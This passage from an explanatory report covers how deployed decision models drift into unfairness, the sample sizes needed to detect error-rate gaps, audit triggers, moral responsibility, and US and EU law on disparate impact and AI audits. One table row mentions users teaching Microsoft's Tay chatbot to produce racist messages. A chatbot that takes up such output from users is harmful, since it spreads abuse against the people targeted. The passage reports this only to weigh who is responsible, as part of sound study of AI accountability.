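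The result is about 680 people with correct applications per group, because only they count towards a false positive rate. If 20% of applications are incorrect, the agency needs true outcomes for about 850 applicants per group.

| Difference to detect | Known outcomes per group | Applicants per group at a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rates of 10% and 20% | 200 correct applications | 250 |
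| False positive rates of 10% and 15% | 680 correct applications | 850 |
| False positive rates of 10% and 12% | 3,840 correct applications | 4,800 |
| True positive rates of 80% and 75% | 1,090 incorrect applications | 5,450 |

True positive rates are harder to monitor when the outcome is rare. Fewer than 90 women a quarter developed pneumonia in the veterans' surgical data, so collecting 1,090 cases would take more than three years.

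Checking more groups causes more false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. To limit this, the agency can divide the 5% among the comparisons, but detecting the 5-point gap then takes about 1,300 correct applications per group instead of 680.

Some groups are too small for any useful test. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a model rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before the paper's test can show that the model puts the group at a disadvantage. Groups this small can also account for most of a measured gap. In Narla's data from the COMPAS score, one model had the largest possible gap in equalized odds, 1.0, which fell to 0.3 without groups of fewer than 30 people in the test data. An agency should report such groups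 as untested, because it has no evidence that the model treats them fairly.

### When outcomes or group membership are missing

The sample sizes above assume that the agency eventually learns the truth about everyone, but a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A welfare agency can at least investigate a random sample of the applications its model didn't flag. In the running example, the model leaves 760 applications per group unflagged, of which 40 are incorrect. If the agency checks 100 of the 760, it can estimate that year's false positive rate to within about half a percentage point. But its estimate of the true positive rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%, because it would expect to find only five of the 40 incorrect ones. About 95 people with correct applications would face an investigation just to test the model.

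If outcomes arrive late or not at all, a monitor can compare the groups' scores. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, rank the members of each group by score, divide them into equal bins and compare the averages of matching bins, such as the top tenth of women and the top tenth of men. They tested this on a model that predicted salaries for invented job seekers. On the second day, a simulated error recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree. The average gap went from $156 in women's favour to $8,677 against them, and the monitor traced it to the education input. The four-fifths convention would have caught the error at only one of the three salary cut-offs they tried.

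Ghosh and colleagues recommend using their measure alongside tests based on outcomes, because scores alone can't show whether a difference between groups reflects a real difference in outcomes. If group B's base rate rises, its scores will rise too and may set off an alarm, even if the error rates are still equal. If what the inputs predict changes, as happened with tailored letters, the scores stay the same and no alarm goes off.

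Missing data on race or sex can also hide a gap. Suppose half of group B don't state their group, and the model wrongly flags 20% of their correct applications but only 10% of those from the half who do. The monitor will show 10% for group B when the true figure is 15%. Guessing people's groups from names or addresses creates a different error. If the guesses are wrong for a fifth of each of two equally large groups, a true gap of 5 points will look like 3, and the agency will need about 1,900 correct applications per group to detect it.

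### What should trigger a new audit?

A fixed date is the simplest trigger for an audit and the hardest to forget. It suits slow changes, such as the drift in Cook County's property tax. But if a model becomes unfair at a random point in the year, an annual audit will find the problem six months later on average.

A change of model should always trigger at least a quick test on stored cases. A full audit after every update may be impractical because comprehensive audits can take months, according to *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026). Ajarra and Basu propose that owners tell the auditor in advance what kinds of model they might switch to. The auditor then uses a sample of the current model's decisions to identify the candidates that would have the same gap in selection rates. Ajarra and Basu prove that this is possible for any finite set of candidates but not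 for extremely flexible classes of model. The method doesn't cover changes in the population, and it doesn't help a customer whose provider changes the model without notice.

The third possible trigger is a change in the population. Tests by Deho and colleagues showed that the size of a change in inputs does not reliably predict which group will lose, but the agency can use Chen and colleagues' first bound as a warning level. In the running example, it would repeat the audit before the two base rates had moved by 14 points in total. It would still need to estimate those base rates.

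The trigger should also cover a decision to use the model on new people. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicted suicidal behaviour. Staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 that number rose to 136 because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader population. Among patients like those in the original population, it was still about 22. These figures measure overall performance, not gaps between groups, but the hospital knew the date of the change and could have scheduled a fairness test for it.

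The second Vanderbilt model, which predicted readmissions, shows why an alarm needs interpretation. Its performance had no clear trend for two and a half years, and then actual readmissions seemed to fall relative to the predictions. The model may have become less reliable, or the hospital may have become better at preventing readmissions.

### What to do after an alarm

The first step is to look for a data error, because correcting one takes little effort and doesn't require a new model. If the data are sound, a new threshold is the quickest change, but it can affect everyone. In Narla's tests on consumer loans, new thresholds almost removed the gap between the lowest and highest income quarters, but they raised the share of borrowers predicted to default from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, when only 20% defaulted. Part of this rise came from a change in what the thresholds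 were meant to optimise. New thresholds also widened the gap in three of the four cases where it had been very small, so an agency that reacts to a false alarm may make its system less fair.

Recalibration corrects the predicted risks and needs less data than training a new model. But applying the same correction to everyone may not close a gap between groups, as the veterans' data showed. Davis, Walsh and Matheny also point out that the licences of some commercial models forbid local recalibration and retraining, so a hospital may not be allowed to try it.

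Retraining can correct more, but it needs recent outcomes, skilled staff and a new audit. Ghosh and colleagues note that retraining too often wastes resources, while waiting too long leaves a worsening model in use. Retraining also can't make up for records that cover only the people the old model flagged.

Withdrawing a model stops its errors at once but brings back whatever it replaced. Davis, Walsh and Matheny report that hospitals have already had to switch off some commercial tools because of drift. In 2022 the three still considered it an open question whether and when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool. The answer depends partly on how fair the alternative is, so an agency should measure that before launch, as Amsterdam did with its caseworkers.

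## Who is responsible when a fair system becomes unfair?

A model can't be held responsible for what it does, so responsibility for a system that becomes unfair depends on which people could have expected the change, noticed it or stopped the system. A pass at launch shows that the maker took some care, but it doesn't excuse anyone who later had reason to check the system again. Discrimination law in the United States and the EU can likewise make employers and landlords liable for effects that nobody intended. Laws on audits and monitoring offer less protection, since few require a new test when only the population has changed.

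### In what sense can a model be unfair?

One philosophical argument starts from Aristotle's remarks on the word "healthy". In the basic sense, only an animal is healthy. We call food healthy because it keeps the animal well, and urine healthy because it is a sign that the animal is well. Similarly, only people act unfairly in the basic sense, and we call a model unfair by analogy because it plays a part in what people do. On this view, we can call a model unfair without holding it responsible.

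On this argument, a being is responsible only if it can set its own goals, is aware of itself, has real alternatives and can give reasons for its actions. A trained model does not meet these conditions on this view, because training fits it to an objective that somebody else chose. "Unfair" still suits a model better than a hammer, because the person holding a hammer controls every blow, while a model, like an economy, keeps running without anyone directing each result.

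Some of the support for this view is outdated because it assumes that a machine will halt or act at random in situations its designers didn't plan for. Today's AI agents handle many such situations. It is also doubtful that a system can't have its own goals just because developers chose its training objective. These doubts matter little for a welfare model that turns 15 inputs into a score. Even if some future system could be responsible for its actions, the agency that chose to use it would still be responsible for that choice. Otherwise, officials could excuse any decision by saying they had only followed the model.

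### How responsibility changes after a pass

The same argument traces unfairness to the data or type of model, to the objective, or to the way a system in use affects what it learns next. It then considers systems that begin by meeting every fairness criterion their makers had chosen. Most of its cases match something that has already come up:

| What happens after the pass | Example | Who answers for it, on this argument |
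|---|---|---|
| The world changes but the data do not | Group B's base rate doubles | The designers, in proportion to how predictable the change was |
| The world changes but the objective does not | Doctors stop accepting race in the kidney formula | The designers, again in proportion to predictability |
| The system keeps learning from what it meets | A patrol model learns from the crimes its own patrols find | An open question |
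| Users attack the system | Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages within hours | The users share responsibility, but the company has to account for it |

A developer who retrains a system could check the data thoroughly and still get an unfair result, because the same data in a different order can produce a different model. Ruling this out might require training the model many times, which can cost too much.

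Basing responsibility on whether a change was predictable is sensible but incomplete. An agency may know that some group's circumstances will change without knowing which group's. The rule also concerns what designers could have known at launch, and provides little guidance on what anyone should do after the change.

The argument's weakest claim is that we shouldn't blame the users of AI for its effects, because they can't predict them. That is fair to a jobseeker or a junior caseworker, but wrong about a welfare agency, which sees applicants and outcomes that the designers never see.

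### Can there be nobody to blame?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control how it behaves. The maker of a machine that keeps learning after release cannot fully predict or control it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

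In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to say which of them is responsible. This differs from Matthias's problem, in which there is no candidate for responsibility. In interviews in 2020 and 2021, some employees of a large technology company did not know who was responsible for its AI systems, and one said that people panic and start pointing fingers when something goes wrong.

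Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argued that responsibility covers several practices, and that we can ask people to explain a decision, change how they work or make amends even when the harm doesn't reflect badly on anyone's character. In 2022, Peter Königs challenged those who believe in the gap to say more exactly when it arises and to explain why it would be so bad if it did.

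Matthias's argument applies less well to a model that stays the same than to one that keeps learning. If a model's rule is fixed, its maker can find out how it treats each kind of application. Nobody can know who will apply next year. But officials face the same uncertainty when they write rules, and few people think that leaves nobody responsible.

### Three versions of the same failure

Suppose first that the change was foreseeable. In the running example, the agency itself introduces the new rules on reporting income, which double group B's base rate and push the gap in selection rates past the agency's tolerance of 10 points. There is no responsibility gap here, because the agency caused the change and could have worked out before launch how far base rates could move before the model failed. Its earlier test makes the failure harder to excuse, because it had already decided that a gap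 of this size was unacceptable.

Suppose nobody could have foreseen the change. After a flood in another region, the seasonal workers from the earlier example move into group B's area. If 1,000 members of the group apply each quarter, the model now wrongly flags 90 of them instead of 60. Matthias is right that nobody is to blame for the first 30 extra errors.

The agency's responsibility changes after the first quarter. If the agency learned the true outcome of every application, and group A also had 1,000 applicants with its original rates, one quarter's data would reveal the difference about four times in five. An agency that waits for an annual audit will wrongly flag another 90 people by the end of the year. It is responsible for those errors if it could reasonably have checked sooner. Most agencies learn only some of the outcomes, so checking sooner isn't always possible.

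The first 30 people still deserve a remedy, even though nobody was at fault. Under Tigard's wider view of responsibility, an agency can owe somebody a correction without being guilty of anything. The US transplant network similarly restored waiting time to Black kidney patients without first deciding which doctors were to blame.

In the third version, an employer buys a language model as a service and the provider changes it without notice. This is a clear case of the problem of many hands, where responsibility is spread across several parties. Facchini argues that accountability normally rests on the assumption that whoever has to explain a system also decides when it changes. Here the employer has to explain hiring decisions made with a model that only the provider controls. The usual advice to monitor continuously gives that job to the employer, who neither makes the change nor sees it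 happen.

The provider can reply that it doesn't know how each customer uses the model. Raman, Shen and colleagues largely accept this in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. They point out that nobody can remove bias from a general-purpose model for every use. If a developer stopped a model from producing racist language, for example, the model might no longer help people find old clauses in property deeds that barred buyers of certain races. They therefore want providers to disclose who uses their models and to pay for research on how training choices affect fairness later. Deployers, who are closer to the people affected, should run the tests and disclose how they use the model, since without disclosure providers and deployers can each blame the other.

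This division of labour is reasonable, but it places too little responsibility on providers when they change a model. A provider can announce a change or attach a version number to every reply, as Facchini recommends, without knowing anything about hiring. If it does neither, it bears much of the responsibility for the time the employer loses in finding the problem. The employer is also partly responsible, because it chose a service that doesn't guarantee a stable model and could have run a set of stored test cases every week.

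### Does passing the test excuse the maker?

Passing a fairness test excuses an AI system's maker only for what the test covered, and only while the test conditions still hold. Amsterdam's good result on nationality could not excuse a disparity that disadvantaged parents, which the city had never measured. The maker also has to tell customers which conditions the result depends on, since a hospital can't watch for a relevant change in its patients if it doesn't know which patients the system was tested on.

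After launch, much of the duty to act passes to whoever can observe the system and stop it. The maker keeps some of that duty, especially if customers can't inspect or adjust the model. For example, a hospital whose licence forbids recalibration can see a gap between groups and switch the model off, but it can't correct the gap.

If duty depends on knowledge, organisations could avoid it by not measuring. The duty therefore has to fall on those who could have found out with reasonable effort, whether or not they did. The people who find a gap also need a way to reach somebody with the authority to act. In Amsterdam the results went to an alderman who had the power to end the project and did so. A data scientist at a software supplier may see similar results but have no power to end a project.

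### Why discrimination law looks at effects

Most of the law on discrimination by employers forbids intentional unequal treatment. In the United States, it can also forbid a practice that has an unequal effect, which lawyers call disparate impact. The Supreme Court accepted this idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about hiring tests that excluded far more Black than white applicants, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. A claim has three steps:

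1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can reply that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served it as well with less disparity.

Intent is irrelevant to these steps, so an honest belief that the system was fair is not a defence. Suppose an employer's tool shortlisted 24% of men and 24% of women when an auditor tested it. A year later, it shortlists 24% of men and 18% of women. A woman who sues would rely on the later figures, and the employer could not rebut her claim with the earlier ones.

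Two more Supreme Court decisions make an old audit even less useful. In *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), the Court held that applicants could challenge each later use of a hiring test's results, not just the original decision to adopt them. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), it held that a fair overall result doesn't protect an employer if one test within the process has a disparate impact. By the same reasoning, an employer whose tool fails for one job could not rely on a good average across all its jobs.

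An audit can still help at the second step if it included evidence that the tool predicts good work, but that evidence can also go out of date. For example, there may have been good evidence for a tool that rewarded tailored letters before applicants used language models to write them, but very little afterwards. An audit also helps an employer defend against a claim of intentional discrimination, although ignoring later warnings may strengthen such a claim.

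US law also limits how an employer can close a gap. The 1991 act forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates did well. The city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Good monitoring records could provide such evidence, but redesigning a test for everyone before its next use is usually safer.

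EU law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people in a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Here too, the discrimination doesn't have to be intentional. A past audit might help show that a rule was once justified, but a court would have to consider the disadvantage the claimant suffered.

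### The federal retreat

Federal agencies in the United States have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling them to make enforcement a low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about job discrimination, told staff to close cases that rested only on disparate impact, the Associated Press reported. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding.

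A law limited to intentional discrimination would miss most systems that become unfair after launch, because drift rarely involves intent. But a president can't repeal a statute, so the 1991 employment rules remain in force, and individuals and states can still sue.

Courts are also considering whether providers can be liable in private lawsuits. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a jobseeker sued Workday, which supplies screening software to employers. A federal judge ruled in July 2024 that the case could continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the judge let other applicants over 40 join the age discrimination claim. These early rulings did not decide whether the software discriminated. If the agency theory succeeds, a provider won't be able to avoid liability just because its customers make the final decision.

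### Audits by the calendar in New York and Colorado

New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. An independent auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex, each race and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. If the tool becomes unfair the day after an audit, the employer can still rely on that audit for a year.

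Enforcement has been weak. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, with each day of use counted separately. The city's consumer and worker protection department mostly waits for complaints, and the state comptroller's auditors reported in December 2025 that the department had received two in two years. The auditors also found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies that the department had reviewed, where it had found one problem.

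Few applicants know enough to complain. They can't see the selection rates for other people, and they may not know that a tool was involved. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in a 2024 study and found only 18 published audits. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

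Colorado planned to go further. Its 2024 act would have required deployers to assess the impact of important automated systems at launch, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification, as Liu describes. It would also have required them to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful unequal effects. A deployer that followed the rules would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, but the state attorney general could have challenged that presumption.

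Legislators postponed the 2024 act and then replaced it with a law that the governor signed in May 2026 and that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the requirements for deployers to assess impacts and run a risk management programme. It mainly requires them to notify people, explain adverse outcomes and offer human review.

These rights may help people correct mistakes in their own cases, but they are poorly suited to finding a gap between groups. In the running example, a caseworker could review any one of group B's 90 wrongly flagged applications, clear the applicant and never learn that the group's error rate had risen. To find the gap, somebody has to add up the results across cases, and the new law doesn't give anyone that job.

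### What courts have ordered

SafeRent Solutions sells a score that landlords use to screen tenants. Black and Hispanic applicants who paid part of their rent with housing vouchers argued that the score put them at a disadvantage because it counted debts and credit history but ignored the vouchers' value. The court let the claims against SafeRent continue even though landlords made the final decisions, and the case later settled.

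SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and a judge approved the agreement in November 2024. For five years the company may not provide a score for applicants with vouchers unless an outside organisation has validated it. Liu points out that the validation is a one-time check, so a new score could pass and become unfair later.

The Justice Department's June 2022 settlement with Meta dealt with the results of Meta's advertising software in live use. The government had alleged that the software showed housing ads to some groups more than others. Meta agreed to compare the people eligible to see each ad with the people who actually saw it. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference between the two groups to 10% or less for 91.7% of covered housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. It then had to report to an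 independent reviewer every four months, with court oversight until June 2026.

Reporting every four months reveals a new gap after two months on average, compared with six for an annual audit. More importantly, Meta had to meet numerical targets, so a bad result would have broken the agreement, while New York employers only have to publish their results.

Meta's settlement also shows the limits of this approach. The company could measure millions of ad deliveries, and it didn't have to wait for true outcomes because the targets concerned only who saw the ads. A small welfare agency that uses equalized odds has neither advantage. The duty also ended on a fixed date, although the audience for housing ads will keep changing. And the settlement required a government willing to sue, which the government is now less likely to do when a case rests on effects alone.

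### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with changes after launch. It puts the strictest duties on high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit. If such a system keeps learning in use, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This rule on feedback loops would cover a hiring model that automatically learns from the people it helped to select.

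This rule would not cover the hospital model whose preventive care changed the recorded outcomes, because the model itself never changed. It is less clear whether the rule covers retraining by hand. In the copy published by DATUREX, Recital 128, an explanatory note at the start of the act, describes learning after release as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An employer that retrains its model once a year could argue that its retraining isn't automatic.

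Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, a check against the act's requirements, after a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy paper that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, explains which modifications are substantial. They are the ones that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affect compliance or change the system's intended purpose. If only the applicants change, the system hasn't been modified, so Article 43 doesn't require a new assessment, however unfair the results become.

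Even when someone changes the system, it can be unclear whether the change is a substantial modification. CERRE considers an employer that retrains a screening model on the latest 12 months of applications, which slightly shifts its performance across groups. In another version, the employer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the supplier's own settings, or the supplier switches to a newer language model. The answer depends partly on how broadly the provider wrote its first assessment. A provider that planned for many kinds of change will need fewer new assessments. CERRE suggests that official guidance should treat a significant change in bias as a sign that a modification is substantial.

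The rule also means that a deployer that makes a substantial modification legally becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. It seems right to hold the organisation that made the change responsible. But the rule could discourage an employer from correcting a gap if changing the cut-off might make it a provider.

CERRE's hospital example shows how a problem can arise between systems. One model estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm afterwards. The first model's supplier updates it under an approved plan, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. The second model now receives estimates unlike those its supplier tested it on, and its alarms may get worse even though neither supplier has made a substantial modification.

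The monitoring required by Article 72 of the AI Act could catch some of these problems. Providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*. They must use this data to check whether the system still complies. The article doesn't specify how large a gap must be, or what else must happen, to require a review. The data may come from deployers, so a provider whose customers don't record outcomes could collect a lot of data and still learn little about fairness. Providers must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

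Under Article 26, deployers must also monitor a high-risk system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. This comes close to the moral principle that whoever can observe and stop a system must do so. Under Article 27, public bodies and some private deployers must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use, and update the assessment if the groups likely to be affected change. This is the closest the act comes to requiring a review when the population changes, but the assessment doesn't have to include a new measurement of error rates.

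A 2026 amendment to European Union law removed one obstacle to monitoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) allows deployers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data is not enough and they meet strict conditions, but it expressly does not require them to look for bias.

### When the EU's rules start

The same amendment postponed most of these duties. The requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 15, 26 and 27, will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

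Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the amendment didn't postpone the parts of the act containing Articles 43 and 72, so both articles formally apply from 2 August 2026. They can have little effect yet, because both involve checking systems against requirements that don't apply until later. The European Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

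Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new requirements apply, the act covers it only after a significant change to its design. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but most private ones have no such deadline. A hiring model launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt until its design changes significantly, even if the applicant pool changes greatly. The employer would still have to obey ordinary discrimination law.

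Liu observes that none of the American and European rules he compares ties the timing of an audit to changes in the market or population. They differ in what they would catch:

| Rule | What leads to a new check | Would it catch an unchanged model that became unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | One year since the last audit | Yes, up to a year late, but the employer need not act |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Launch, each year, or a substantial modification | Probably, up to a year late |
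| Colorado's 2026 act | No regular check | Only if individual complaints reveal a pattern |
| SafeRent settlement | A new score | No |
| Meta settlement | Every four months until June 2026 | Yes, within about four months |
| EU AI Act, Article 43 | A substantial modification | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Nothing specific, but data collection is continuous | It depends on the provider's monitoring plan |

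### Can people claim compensation in the EU?

The AI Act mainly sets rules for companies and lets authorities punish those that break them, so people who have lost out need another law to claim compensation. The EU's new product liability directive may seem to offer that. It covers software, including AI, in products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can consider a product's ability to keep learning when judging whether it is defective. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if the defect comes from an update, or the lack of a safety update, that was within the manufacturer's control.

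But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. According to its introduction, discrimination does not by itself create liability. A woman who loses a job because a screening tool has become unfair can't claim under the directive, however defective the tool was. A patient injured because a hospital model has become worse at detecting pneumonia in women may have a claim, but only for her injury.

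In 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier to get evidence from companies and to prove what caused the harm. Job applicants therefore have to rely on discrimination law, usually against the employer. Once they have shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Showing such facts is difficult because a rejected applicant can't see how the tool treated everyone else, and the employer may not have measured this since launch.
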